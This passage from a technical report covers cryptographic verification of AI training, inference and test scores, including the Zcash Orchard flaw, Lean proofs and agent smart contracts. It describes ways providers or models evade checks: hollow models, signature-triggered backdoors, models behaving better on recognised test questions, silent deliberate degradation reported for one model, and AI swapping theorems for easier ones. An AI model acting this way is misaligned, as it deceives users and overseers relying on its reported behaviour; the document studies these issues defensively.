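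Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for single-digit percentage overhead and estimate 2 to 10% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of $100 million. These figures are largely not based on a working system.

| Part | Status | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible GPU arithmetic | measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama with eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Hashing during training | estimated for an optimised program | 0.5–1.5% slower |
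| Proof of one full step of the 405B model | estimated | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
| Proof of a floating-point backward pass | not yet built | |
| Open network device for 400 Gbit/s | not yet built | |
| Matching network traffic to tensors | unsolved | |

The reproducibility figure may not hold on larger clusters. It rose with the length of the text, and it applies to set-ups where each GPU computes whole matrix products. Large runs usually split single products among the GPUs of one machine, and the reproducible ways of adding up the parts reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom program to avoid this loss. They call the backward-pass proof the riskiest item because its failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable prototype in about 36 months, for dense models only. Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement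 learning and runs across several data centres would need extensions.

The estimate also depends on proving very few steps. In a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000, and fully proving one costs $14,000, or 14 times as much. The budget includes about $326,000 for proofs, which covers ten full steps and thousands of smaller checks. The security analysis uses 1,000 sampled steps, and fully proving them would cost $14 million, more than the rest of the overhead combined. Even then, any particular altered step would have only a 1% chance of being sampled.

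### Compute limits and international agreements

Small samples are enough to check a claim about total compute, because a trainer who wants to evade a limit has to hide a lot of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in 2025. Both rules relied on companies' own reports.

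Under the proposal, the trainer publishes a maximum before the run, and each proof includes a running total that must stay below it. The trainer could still cheat by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. A larger model wouldn't fit the shape of the committed weights, and extra steps would show up as extra traffic on the network device. Extra data would be missing from the committed dataset. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks would find a missing item with probability

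1 − α^(−Q).

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If Meta had hidden enough of the training data to claim a total just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, four checks would have had a 99.5% chance of detecting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way costs $15,000 to $25,000.

The proposal fixes the starting weights but doesn't yet prove that they are random, so a company could train a model secretly for a month, commit to the result as its "starting" weights, and declare only the rest of the run. The trainer could close this gap by generating the starting weights from a public seed, using a rule that anyone can repeat. The proposal lists this as an upgrade that is not yet fully specified.

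Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties come with inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification regime since it took effect in 1975. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who also intend their design for use in treaties, argue that a way to verify AI training has to exist before states negotiate. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years and argue that their design would be ready sooner. They also argue that states can't base a treaty on one chip vendor's assurances.

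The design still needs some trusted hardware because the auditor relies on the network device. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device, and the trainer has to trust that it leaks nothing. In the weaker version, the device is a commercial network card that attests to its own software, so the auditor must again trust a vendor.

### Runs that nobody declared

All of these proofs depend on the company announcing the training run. If it also trained a second model in another building, it would have no reason to publish a commitment for that model, and even perfect proofs about the first model would reveal nothing about the second.

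A verifier would have to find such a run by accounting for chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a 405B-class run takes about ten million GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 GPUs could finish one in under three months using 5% of them. The verifier would therefore need a nearly complete list of the company's chips, compiled from sales records, electricity use and inspections. It would also need an explanation of what each group of chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that trusted AI models could search surveillance video from data centres for violations.

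Network devices would help at known sites, because training machines normally exchange gradients, which are far larger than the text a chat service sends and receives. A company could reduce this traffic by exchanging updates less often, though training would then be somewhat less efficient.

Proofs of inference could add some pressure to declare training runs. If a law required every public model to match the final weights of a declared run, a company couldn't openly sell access to a model from an undeclared run. It could still use that model internally, for instance to speed up its own research, and a treaty partner would probably worry most about that.

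### Replaying sampled steps instead

For declared runs, a verifier could recompute a random part of the training instead of using proofs. It would load the stored weights, optimiser state and data for that part, rerun it, and compare the result with the published hash. Repeating a step costs about as much as the step itself, or $1,000 in the example above, compared with $14,000 for a proof. Checking 1,000 steps would cost about 1% of the training budget.

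Storage limits the verifier's choice of steps. One copy of the 405B model's weights takes up about 810 GB, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 81 PB. Saving one every 100 steps would take 810 TB, plus the optimiser's state, but the verifier would have to repeat whole stretches of 100 steps. Checking ten stretches also means repeating 1% of the run, but it counts as only ten draws. If the trainer had altered 1,000 consecutive steps, the verifier would miss them about 90% of the time. The proposed proofs have the same storage problem, because the trainer also has to recompute the selected steps.

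Faulty chips complicate both methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about one silent calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of this size. If each error affected a different step, an honest trainer would fail between one and ten of 1,000 sampled checks. The verifier would have to tolerate a few failures, which could let a dishonest trainer hide small changes.

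Xia and colleagues classify replay as a method with statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also gives statistical guarantees, because it checks only a sample. Its proofs add secrecy, since a verifier who replays a training step needs the weights, the data and the training code. A national regulator with the legal power to inspect could demand these, or have the company repeat the steps on machines the regulator controls, and replay would then be cheaper than proofs.

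Two rival states would probably not hand over their best models. They could build a sealed facility that both inspect and that releases only a pass or a fail, but each would have to trust that nothing else gets out. If they can't agree on such a facility, paying 14 times as much per training step for a proof may be reasonable, provided that someone first proves a floating-point backward pass.

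## The Zcash Orchard flaw and errors in proof systems

The soundness errors quoted so far, such as Sable's one chance in 10³¹, apply to protocols on paper. A customer relies on a program that checks a long list of equations written by engineers. If they left one out, the theorem about the protocol is still true, but the program accepts claims it should reject. In 2026 the developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency, learned that their program had contained such an error for four years.

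### The missing constraint

Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. Its Orchard pool opened in May 2022 and has since grown to more than 4.5 million coins, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability*. The computers that run the network can't see the amounts, so they accept a payment only if it comes with a proof that it follows the rules, for example that the payer owns the coins and hasn't already spent them. Engineers write these rules as equations called constraints, and the complete set of constraints is called a circuit.

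In June 2026, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby disclosed in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that one part of this circuit had too few constraints. The circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a number, and a dishonest payer could give the multiplication false inputs and still pass the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as a missing copy constraint. A circuit lays out its values in a table, and a value that two steps share appears in two cells. A copy constraint forces both cells to hold the same value. Without it, each step can be correct by itself while the two steps use different values.

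According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), the multiplication was part of the check that ties a payment to the right key. An attacker who bypassed that check could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* reports that Josh Swihart, who runs the company that develops Zcash's wallet, said the flaw was "in the handwritten rules" and that the cryptography and the software that creates proofs were sound.

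### Why honest use hides the error

The rounded square root from the section on sumcheck shows how such a gap stays hidden. To prove that the root of 50 is 7, the prover shows that 50 − 7² = 1 and (8² − 1) − 50 = 13 are both in a table of small non-negative numbers. Suppose an engineer forgets the second condition. An honest prover still sends 7, and its proof still passes. But a dishonest prover can now send 3, because 50 − 3² = 41 is in the table. The second condition would have ruled this out, since (4² − 1) − 50 = −35 is negative.

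Ordinary tests run the honest software and confirm that its proofs pass, so they would miss this flaw. Yi Sun (2026) writes in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* that unit tests cannot detect a missing constraint and that human auditors easily overlook one. A tester can feed the circuit wrong values on purpose to see whether it rejects them, but that covers only the wrong values the tester thought of.

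Forged Orchard proofs would also have looked like any others, and the pool hides its amounts, so nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether an attacker used the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, because skilled cryptographers had missed the error for years and few people had the tools to find it, but this is a guess and they tell users not to rely on it. They propose a new pool, with strict accounting for every coin that leaves Orchard, which would show whether more coins came out than went in. A reader who replied to the disclosure objected that a counterfeiter could move the fake coins first, so the honest holders who moved last would bear the loss.

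### Finding and fixing it

Shielded Labs, a Swiss non-profit, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for such errors. A month earlier, an AI-assisted researcher had found a critical flaw that had gone unnoticed for about six years in another Zcash program. Anthropic released its Opus 4.8 model on 28 May. Hornby used it to review the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, he also wrote a working exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced counterfeit coins without limit.

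The developers disabled Orchard before patching the circuit, because a patch would have shown attackers where to look. Their first attempt to disable it failed on 1 June, and a second took effect early on 2 June. On 3 June they restored the pool with a corrected circuit and a new verifying key, the public data verifiers use to check proofs. BlockSec (2026) reports that the coin lost over 40% of its value and that several earlier audits had missed the error. From 8 June, two consultants from zkSecurity spent a week auditing Orchard and its underlying proof software, looking mainly for other missing constraints.

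### Why language-model circuits face the same risk

Orchard's circuit covers one kind of payment, whereas a prover for a language model needs constraints for matrix products, attention, softmax, normalisation, activation functions and rounding, and for every link between them. A missing link would let a provider compute each layer correctly on numbers that the previous layer did not produce. Xia and colleagues found an error of this type in zkLLM's public code, which still accepted proofs after they had changed the weights.

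Approximation adds a problem that Orchard didn't have. After rounding, a row of softmax results adds up to 1 only roughly, so the constraint has to allow a margin. Engineers notice at once if the margin is too tight, because honest proofs fail, but a margin that is too loose causes no such failures and gives a cheating prover room to alter the results. Everyday testing therefore pushes engineers towards margins that are too loose.

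A check that is correct for small circuits can also fail when the number of operations grows. In the lookup argument, each use of a value s adds 1/(β + s) to a sum. If the arithmetic is modulo 13 and a cheating prover uses a false value 5 exactly 13 times, those uses add 13/(β + 5), which is zero, so the false value disappears from the sum. In its audit of the OpenVM proof system, zkSecurity describes the remedy of keeping the total number of lookups below the prime modulus. Payments rarely approach this limit, but Llama2-7B computes about 350,000 activations per token. With a prime of 2.1 billion, activations alone would reach the limit at about 6,000 tokens, so a builder would have to split the lookups into separate checks.

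If someone found a flaw like Orchard's in a prover for language models, the old proofs could no longer be trusted, even if no one had cheated. An evaluator would still have the prompts, the replies and the model commitment, and could ask the company to prove the same replies again with the corrected circuit. Zcash has no single company that could be asked to redo its old proofs.

### FlashProve in Lean

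zkSecurity audited OpenVM 2.0 in four phases, with two consultants working for two to four weeks on each. The auditors assumed that an attacker could submit any data as a proof. Such an audit can still miss errors.

Formal verification aims to rule out a whole class of errors. An engineer writes the desired property as a mathematical statement, a person or an AI model writes a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. All the projects below use Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, does this checking. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but has to read the statement carefully, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

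Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean to state and prove FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers, according to Help Net Security. Customers would normally run the much faster C++ verifier, which has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but that evidence depends on which bad proofs the testers thought to include. In a serious dispute, a customer could run the slow Lean verifier instead.

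Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Somebody has to check that the Lean statements match the paper, and the release includes an interactive visualiser to help. The prover has no formal proof of correctness. An error in the prover could leak the weights or make honest proofs fail, but it couldn't make a false claim pass, because the soundness theorem allows for a prover that cheats. The system still relies on assumptions about its hash function, as every Fiat-Shamir system does.

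The mathematics on paper can also be wrong. Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, developed a method of adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. According to its article *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the method's guarantees depend on about 30 pages of intricate argument that no peer reviewer had checked. Succinct did not want to ship the method on that basis, so it turned to formal verification. In FlashProve-Next, Song labels each technical claim as a definition, a proof on paper, a Lean theorem, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question, so a reader can see which claims a computer has checked.

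### Eleven missing theorems in SP1

Succinct also makes SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine for programs compiled to RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the circuits for 62 instructions.

Each theorem covers one instruction. It assumes that a row of the circuit's table satisfies the constraints and matches the machine's state before the instruction. From this it follows that the state afterwards is the one the RISC-V standard requires. The proofs take several other things for granted:

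- the tools that translate SP1's constraints and the RISC-V standard into Lean;
- the lookup tables;
- the consistency of memory between instructions;
- the channels that connect one table to another;
- four explicit assumptions about settings, such as that SP1's memory protection is off.

A missing constraint in one of the connecting channels would escape all of these proofs.

In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) checked the theorems for the Ethereum Foundation and found complete, correct ones for only 51 of the 62 instructions. Three instructions had no theorem. Six theorems about loading data from memory relied on unfinished steps, and four of these also described the wrong operation, loading one byte where the instruction loads two or four.

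The theorem for a comparison instruction had a subtler fault. Because of a copying mistake, it assumed that the same cell held both 0 and 1. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof, but the proof showed nothing about the circuit. Alex Hicks, who also reviewed Gunton's article, found the mistake using an AI model that compared each theorem's assumptions with the standard. The circuit itself was correct, and the repaired theorem was easy to prove.

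The circuit for a jump instruction called JALR did have a bug. It omitted a step that clears the last bit of the target address, so SP1's prover crashed on some valid programs. The theorem had assumed that the addresses that caused these crashes never occur. A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the problem, and Succinct fixed it. An attacker could not have used the bug to forge a proof, but could have used it to stop a service. Reservoir's *sp1 clean native* describes a newer Lean project for SP1 that proves both soundness and completeness, with no unfinished steps in its soundness theorems.

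### AI-written proofs for Plonky3 and RISC Zero

The virtual machines SP1 and RISC Zero both build on Plonky3, an open toolkit for hash-based proofs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, checked eight small parts of this software, including RISC Zero's test that a piece of data belongs to a Merkle tree.

One part is the folding step, which halves a long list by combining its values at x and −x using a random number β:

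(f(x) + f(−x) + β·(f(x) − f(−x))/x) / 2.

If f(t) = 3 + 2t, x = 5 and β = 4, then f(5) = 13 and f(−5) = −7, and the formula gives (6 + 16)/2 = 11, which is 3 + 2·4. Klaus and colleagues proved that their program computes this formula for every permitted input and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. They assumed that the inputs are smaller than the prime and that the prime's square fits into 64 bits.

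Their program differs from the one in Plonky3, though, because the translation tool could not handle the original, which works with many kinds of number. They rewrote its core for 64-bit integers and say the two versions are equivalent, but users have to trust that claim.

AI wrote some of the proofs. A system called Aleph proved two theorems about a function that decides how much each round shrinks the list, but four others about the same function remained unproved in the public code. Klaus and colleagues found that AI systems did well on case distinctions and simple arithmetic, while people still had to decide what to prove and find the properties that hold throughout a loop. Wrong AI proofs do no damage because the Lean kernel rejects them. An AI system that replaced a theorem with an easier one without anyone noticing would be more dangerous, so Yi Sun's team at Axiom, which develops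 OpenVM, uses a separate program to check that the statements stay the same.

That team's proofs directly address errors like Orchard's. The team extracted the constraints of OpenVM's circuits for two widely used hash functions from the production code and proved that any table satisfying them contains the correct hash. If the extraction and the reference definitions of the hashes are right, neither circuit is missing a constraint. Shielded Labs has started a similar project for Orchard.

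The method is harder to apply to language models. The US standards agency NIST publishes an exact definition of these hash functions, which anyone can compare with the Lean version. The integer version of Llama 4 Maverick has no such published standard, so the people who build the prover also write the reference, and they could make the same mistake in both.

### Trusting open code or a closed chip

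A customer who accepts a proof trusts the hash function, the circuit, the verifier and the computer that runs the verifier. Everything except the computer's hardware can be public, so the customer can read the code, pay an auditor or use a verifier that someone else wrote. Hardware attestation requires trust in a vendor's firmware and signing keys, and outsiders can't read or replace the keys.

Flaws in silicon are also harder to repair than flaws in proof circuits. Zcash's developers replaced the broken circuit five days after Hornby found the flaw, although they had to freeze the pool for a day and persuade the whole network to upgrade. A hardware vendor can update firmware about as quickly, but it can't correct a flaw in the silicon with an update, and customers may have to buy new chips.

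The argument for attestation is that it is simpler to use and has been used more in practice. Cloud companies run it every day, while FlashProve is still a research prototype. Experts missed the Orchard error for four years, even though the code was public throughout. A circuit flaw is also easier to exploit at scale, because a cheat can forge any number of proofs on an ordinary computer. A physical attack on a chip requires access to the machine, though a cheating provider may already have it.

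A provider could also supply both a proof and a hardware attestation. To cheat, it would then need both a flaw in the proof's circuit and a way to defeat the chip. On well-tuned, busy servers, attestation adds negligible overhead compared with generating the proof.

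## What a valid proof leaves unproved

If the engineers have written every constraint correctly, a proof passes only if its claim is true. But the claim is only that the company knows weights that open the commitment C and that these weights turn the prompt into the reply. If a model wrongly gives Cusco as the capital of Peru, the company can still attach a valid proof to that answer.

### Small models with a large declared size

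A valid proof doesn't confirm that the provider ran a model of the declared size, even though the public recipe fixes the number of layers and weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can declare a large architecture and fill it with weights that do only the work of a small model. The provider can then run the small model for its customers and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

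The simplest way to pass off a small model as a larger one is to add empty layers. Each layer of a transformer calculates an adjustment and adds it to its input. If all the weights in a layer are zero, the adjustment is zero and the input passes through unchanged. A 6-layer model followed by six empty layers gives the same replies as the 6-layer model alone, but a proof for 12 layers still passes.

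A provider can also make the model look wider by copying numbers. Where the small model holds (1, 3) for a token, the declared model holds (1, 3, 1, 3). Both lists have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation treats them alike, and the later steps work on identical copies. If the width doubles from 512 to 1,024, a square weight matrix grows from 262,144 entries to about 1.05 million. Half of the larger matrix's entries are zeros, and the rest are two copies of the original matrix. Copying fails if the architecture encodes each token's position with a fixed formula that depends on the width, but many recent models don't.

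Gong and colleagues combined both tricks on a small model and used zkGPT to prove the result. The hollow model ran as fast as the small one, while an honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate a token. Proving the hollow model took 4.81 times as long as proving the small one, close to the 4.74 times for the honest model, and both proofs were 88.3 KB. The customer can't see the zeros because the proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

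A proof establishes that a result is correct, so a provider that knows a shortcut can reach that result with less work even if the proof system has no flaw. Song argues that reconstructing a valid record of a run takes at least as much work as honest inference, but that doesn't help if honest inference on the committed weights takes little work. His system would presumably accept a hollow model too, because every sampled block would be correct.

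The savings from running a smaller model depend on how often the provider has to produce a proof. With FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, a provider that proved every reply would use only about 1.4% of its computing to run the model, so a smaller model would save almost nothing. If it proved 1% of its replies, running the model would account for 58% of its computing, and a model that ran 3.1 times as fast would cut the total by about 39%.

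The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 IEEE security conference still doubted that a provider would have a motive to exaggerate a model's size. They argued that customers usually judge a model by its answers, which might reveal a large exaggeration, and that a modest one saves little. Gong and colleagues reply that modest savings add up for a large service, and that companies advertise the number of weights. They also found a glossary by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, that describes these proofs as containing "details such as model size and parameters".

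A hollow model is a smaller problem for an evaluator than for a customer who pays for size. It gives the same replies during tests and afterwards, so the test results remain valid. A company also generally can't make a large model look small to evade a rule that applies only to large models, because a small architecture can't reproduce the large model's replies.

Gong and colleagues discuss several responses, none of which fully solves the problem:

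- The provider could prove that its weight matrices aren't all zeros. This adds a proof for every matrix, and a provider can build idle layers from other numbers. For example, a layer with ReLU outputs zero if every sum includes a large enough negative constant, whatever the other weights are.
- An auditor could send difficult prompts without warning, or have the provider switch off parts of the model and see whether the answers get worse. This makes cheating riskier but guarantees nothing.
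- Trusted hardware could check which computation actually ran, but then customers have to trust a chip vendor again.

Customers could also stop paying for size and pay for measured quality instead. A company can prove a test score without revealing its weights.

### How to prove a test score

Peng and colleagues treat proofs of test scores as a separate category, alongside proofs of training and inference. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked the idea out in detail and tried it on several kinds of model. For a multiple-choice test, it works like this:

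1. The company commits to its weights.
2. It runs the model on every question and proves each run against the same commitment.
3. For each question, it proves which option got the highest score.
4. It compares that option with the answer key, adds up the correct answers and proves the total.

Step 3 needs a trick because finding a maximum isn't an addition or a multiplication. Suppose the four options score 2, 5, 3 and 1, and the prover claims the maximum is 5. The circuit subtracts 4, one less than the claimed maximum, from every score and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. The proof passes only if every result is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1. A claim of 3 would fail because the results would be 0, 3, 1 and 0, and a claim of 6 would fail because the results would all be 0.

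For step 4, let d be the number of the chosen option minus the number of the correct one. In a common method, the prover supplies a number t, and the mark for the question is b = 1 − d·t, with the added condition that d·b = 0. If the answer is correct, d is zero, so b must be 1. If it is wrong, d isn't zero, so b must be 0 to meet the condition. The score is the sum of the marks.

The company can then choose how much to reveal. If it publishes the separate proofs, anyone can see every answer and calculate other statistics, but a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. If it adds a further proof that reveals only the total, the answers stay secret, but outsiders can't see the pattern of mistakes either.

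In 2024, proving a model's test score was practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per proof for a simple network with 3,600 weights. A language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds per token and needed a 219 GB proving key. At that speed, a test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken about 32 days unless the company ran the proofs in parallel. FlashProve is so much faster that proving time is no longer the main obstacle for tests with short questions. The score still applies only to the integer version of the model.

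### Linking the score to the served model

A proven score would be of little use if the company then served a different model. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. In their example, a vendor fine-tunes a model to be safe, publishes the fine-tuned model's safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. A customer can catch this by checking that the proof for a reply refers to the same commitment as the proof for the score.

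Volkswagen's cars kept the same engines and software after emissions tests, but the software reduced emissions only when it recognised test conditions. A model that recognised test questions and behaved better on them would likewise have the same weights throughout, so every proof would pass.

South and colleagues also point out that a proof made after the reply shows only that the committed model can produce that reply. The provider might have used another model that happened to give the same text. This hardly matters to a customer, who received what the promised model would have written, but it does matter to a rival who wants to know what a company's chips were doing at the time.

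### What the choice of test can hide

A company can train its model on the test questions, and the proof of its high score will still be valid. To prevent this, someone else can choose the questions after the company has committed to its weights, as the auditor does in zkLLMPoT. A regulator could also keep a secret test and publish only its hash, so that every company faces the same questions. But if a company keeps its own test secret, outsiders learn almost nothing from a proven score, because the questions could be trivial.

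An average can hide serious failures. Suppose a face-recognition model is right for 99% of 900 lighter-skinned people and 65% of 100 darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 95.6%, and a proof that reveals only this figure does not show the gap between the two groups. An auditor could require a separate proven score for each group, but only for groups that someone has listed in advance.

A company can also take many tests and publish only the best result. If a poor model had a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. Each proof would still be correct, so to rule this out the company would have to announce in advance which tests it was going to run.

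Marking is harder for open-ended questions. If a test asks for computer code, someone has to run the code to check it. Anyone can do this if the company publishes the code, but a company that keeps it secret also has to prove that the code ran correctly and gave the right result. If another AI model marks the answers, the company also has to commit to that model and prove that it was run correctly.

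### Discarded replies

A provider that can choose its random seed can generate many replies to one prompt and send only the one it likes best, along with a valid proof for that reply. Suppose 5% of a model's replies to a question recommend the provider's own product. If the provider generates 60 replies, it has a 95% chance of getting at least one that recommends the product.

If the provider always picks the highest-scoring token, each prompt has only one possible reply, so the provider has no other reply to choose. Song's system allows random sampling, with the customer and the provider each contributing a number, but the provider can keep trying new numbers until it gets a reply it likes. Song explicitly excludes this kind of cheating from his guarantee. He can't just remove the provider's number, because a customer who controlled all the randomness could send the same prompt repeatedly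 and learn about the model's hidden scores.

A standard solution is for the provider to publish a hash of its number before it sees the prompt. The customer then sends the prompt with a number of their own, and the software derives the sampling noise from both. The provider can't change its number afterwards, and the customer can't predict it. The provider could still fake a technical error to get another attempt, but the customer would see the error, and frequent errors would look suspicious.

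### Planted backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to hide one in a classifier. The altered model checks whether its input contains a signature that only the trainer can make. Nobody without the trainer's secret key can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, so even a very long test will miss it.

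An identity proof doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the company committed to the weights that contain it. The proof passes both during the test and when someone uses the signal. An auditor with access to the weights might notice the signature check. But for one type of simple network, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A proof of correct training with an outside random seed would block that method, but it wouldn't stop a trainer from planting a backdoor through the training data.

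### Which properties a proof can establish

The table gives the extra condition for each property, or explains what remains unproved.

| Property | Can a proof establish it? | Extra condition or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model does as much work as its size suggests | No | An auditor has to inspect the weights, or trusted hardware has to check the computation |
| Score on a test | Yes | Someone else chooses the test after the company commits |
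| Same model on every call | Yes, for every call with a proof | All customers see the same C; random audits cover the other calls |
| Number format | Yes | C covers the format, and the company serves the version it proves |
| Hidden system prompt | Yes, that it is the committed one | An auditor has to read it to know what it contains |
| Training data | Not with a proof of inference | A proof of training can show that every batch came from a committed dataset |
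| No planted backdoor | No | Proven training with outside randomness rules out some methods |
| Truth of the input | No | A signature can show where data came from, but not that it is true |
| No second model used elsewhere | No | Inspectors have to account for the company's chips |
| No discarded replies | Yes | The reply is deterministic, or the company can't choose the randomness |
| Safe or honest behaviour | Only for specific, precisely written rules | A proof can't cover every possible prompt |

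In Song's system, the published value covers the hidden system prompt, the sampling rule and the number formats as well as the weights. If the provider changes the system prompt, it has to publish a new value, so customers can see that something changed. But a system prompt written to make the model favour certain products can pass every check for years if the provider doesn't change it.

The truth of the input matters more when a model uses tools. If a search tool returns a false news report, the proof shows only that the model processed that report correctly. Song's guarantee excludes the accuracy of tool results. It also excludes content from other models, such as a summary of hidden reasoning, unless the provider commits to those models separately.

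### What identity adds to outside testing

As the table shows, an identity proof doesn't cover the model's behaviour, which may be what people care about most. But outside tests of that behaviour are only useful later if the same model is still running. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kind it receives in service, and gets no dangerous replies. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous replies is below about 0.03%. If proofs show that the same model is still running, this result also applies to later replies, as long as the prompts stay similar.

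The 0.03% limit still allows up to 300 dangerous replies a day in a service that sends a million, and it doesn't apply to someone who deliberately searches for bad prompts. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could still help regulators who allow only approved models, and could reveal that someone has compromised a server. Ticong describes another possible use, by businesses that test a model for a particular task before letting employees use it.

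According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the documentation for Anthropic's Fable model said in June 2026 that the model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought argues that AI companies should take guarantees about the running system as seriously as their published specifications of how a model should behave. If a company weakened a model by swapping its weights or changing a committed prompt, the affected replies would fail a proof for the declared model. The proofs would pass if the classifier and the weakening were part of the committed system, but an auditor with access to the full configuration could still find the rule and make it public.

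Some rules about behaviour are precise enough for a proof to show directly that a model followed them. Song's system can prove that every token of a reply fits a required data format, such as a form with fixed fields, and it checks every step rather than a sample. A company could also commit to a safety filter and prove, for each reply, that the filter rated it below a published threshold. But the filter is itself a model that makes mistakes, and a dangerous reply that it wrongly rates below the threshold would still come with a valid proof.

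## Smart contracts that act only on a proven model output

In most of the systems so far, a person checks the proof and decides what to do if it fails. A smart contract can do both. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers, and it moves funds when the conditions in its code hold. Anyone can read the code, and every computer in the network runs it. Once someone deposits money in the contract, only the code can move it, unless the author kept the power to change the program.

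*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic pattern, in which a provider posts a commitment to the model, runs the model on its own machines, and posts the output with a proof. The contract checks the proof and then acts, for example by releasing a payment.

### Two agents negotiate a price

Suppose two companies let AI agents negotiate the price of a dataset licence. The licence is a token on a blockchain, so a smart contract can hold and transfer it.

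1. The seller deposits the licence and a $200 bond. The buyer deposits $1,000, the most it could pay, and its own $200 bond.
2. Each company posts a commitment to its agent, covering the weights, the instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Both agents always pick the highest-scoring token, so each input has only one possible reply.
3. The seller's agent replies to a fixed opening message with an offer of $900. The seller posts the offer with a proof, and the contract records it.
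4. The buyer's agent replies to the recorded offer with a bid of $700. The buyer posts the bid with a proof that the committed agent turns an offer of $900 into a bid of $700.
5. The contract checks the proof. It takes the commitment and the offer from its own records, so the buyer can't prove a bid on some other offer.
6. The seller's agent accepts, and the seller proves that reply too. The contract pays the seller $700, returns the remaining $300 and both bonds, and gives the buyer the licence.

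If the buyer's managers try to bid $500 instead, the contract rejects the bid because they have no valid proof for it. Each input must also include the contract's address and the round number, or the buyer could reuse a proof of the same offer from an earlier negotiation.

### When an agent withholds its proof

Suppose the buyer's agent replies with a bid of $850, but the licence is now worth only $600 to the buyer. The buyer can't forge a lower bid, but it can choose not to post anything. The contract can't distinguish a stalling buyer from one whose GPU has crashed. Without a deadline, the deposits could stay locked forever.

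The contract therefore gives each side a fixed time, say 24 hours, and sets a default outcome if that side doesn't respond. A contract runs only when someone sends it a message, so the seller has to call it after the deadline to trigger the default. Here the default cancels the sale, returns the licence and the $1,000, and gives the buyer's bond to the seller. The $200 bond is too small, because the buyer avoids a $250 loss by staying silent. A $300 bond would have been enough, by the same reasoning as for audit penalties.

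A contract can set a harsher default for a party that doesn't respond in time. In *TAO*, which settles disputes about model outputs, a party that misses a deadline loses that round. In a negotiation, the contract could treat the buyer's silence as acceptance of the seller's offer, but then the seller would have a reason to flood the network so that the buyer's message never arrived.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a milder default. In its example, a family sets aside €300 for a travel agency's agent, which collects the money by proving that it has booked three nights and obtained a visa. If it doesn't do so within 30 days, the family gets a refund. This works because the agent loses its fee if it submits no proof. However, the proofs show that each action respects the agreed terms, regardless of which model chose it, and the parties use hardware attestation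 to check the program that enforces those terms, so they still have to trust a chip vendor.

### Why a rival can believe the commitment

A buyer who says "my agent never pays more than $800" may be bluffing, and the seller may hold out for more. If a smart contract accepts only bids proven to come from the agent, the buyer can't give in. The seller has to trust the proof system, including its circuit, and that most of the blockchain's computers are honest, but it doesn't have to trust the buyer or a chip maker. A contract could instead check a signature from trusted hardware, which takes much less computation, but anyone who extracted the signing key from a chip could then approve any bid.

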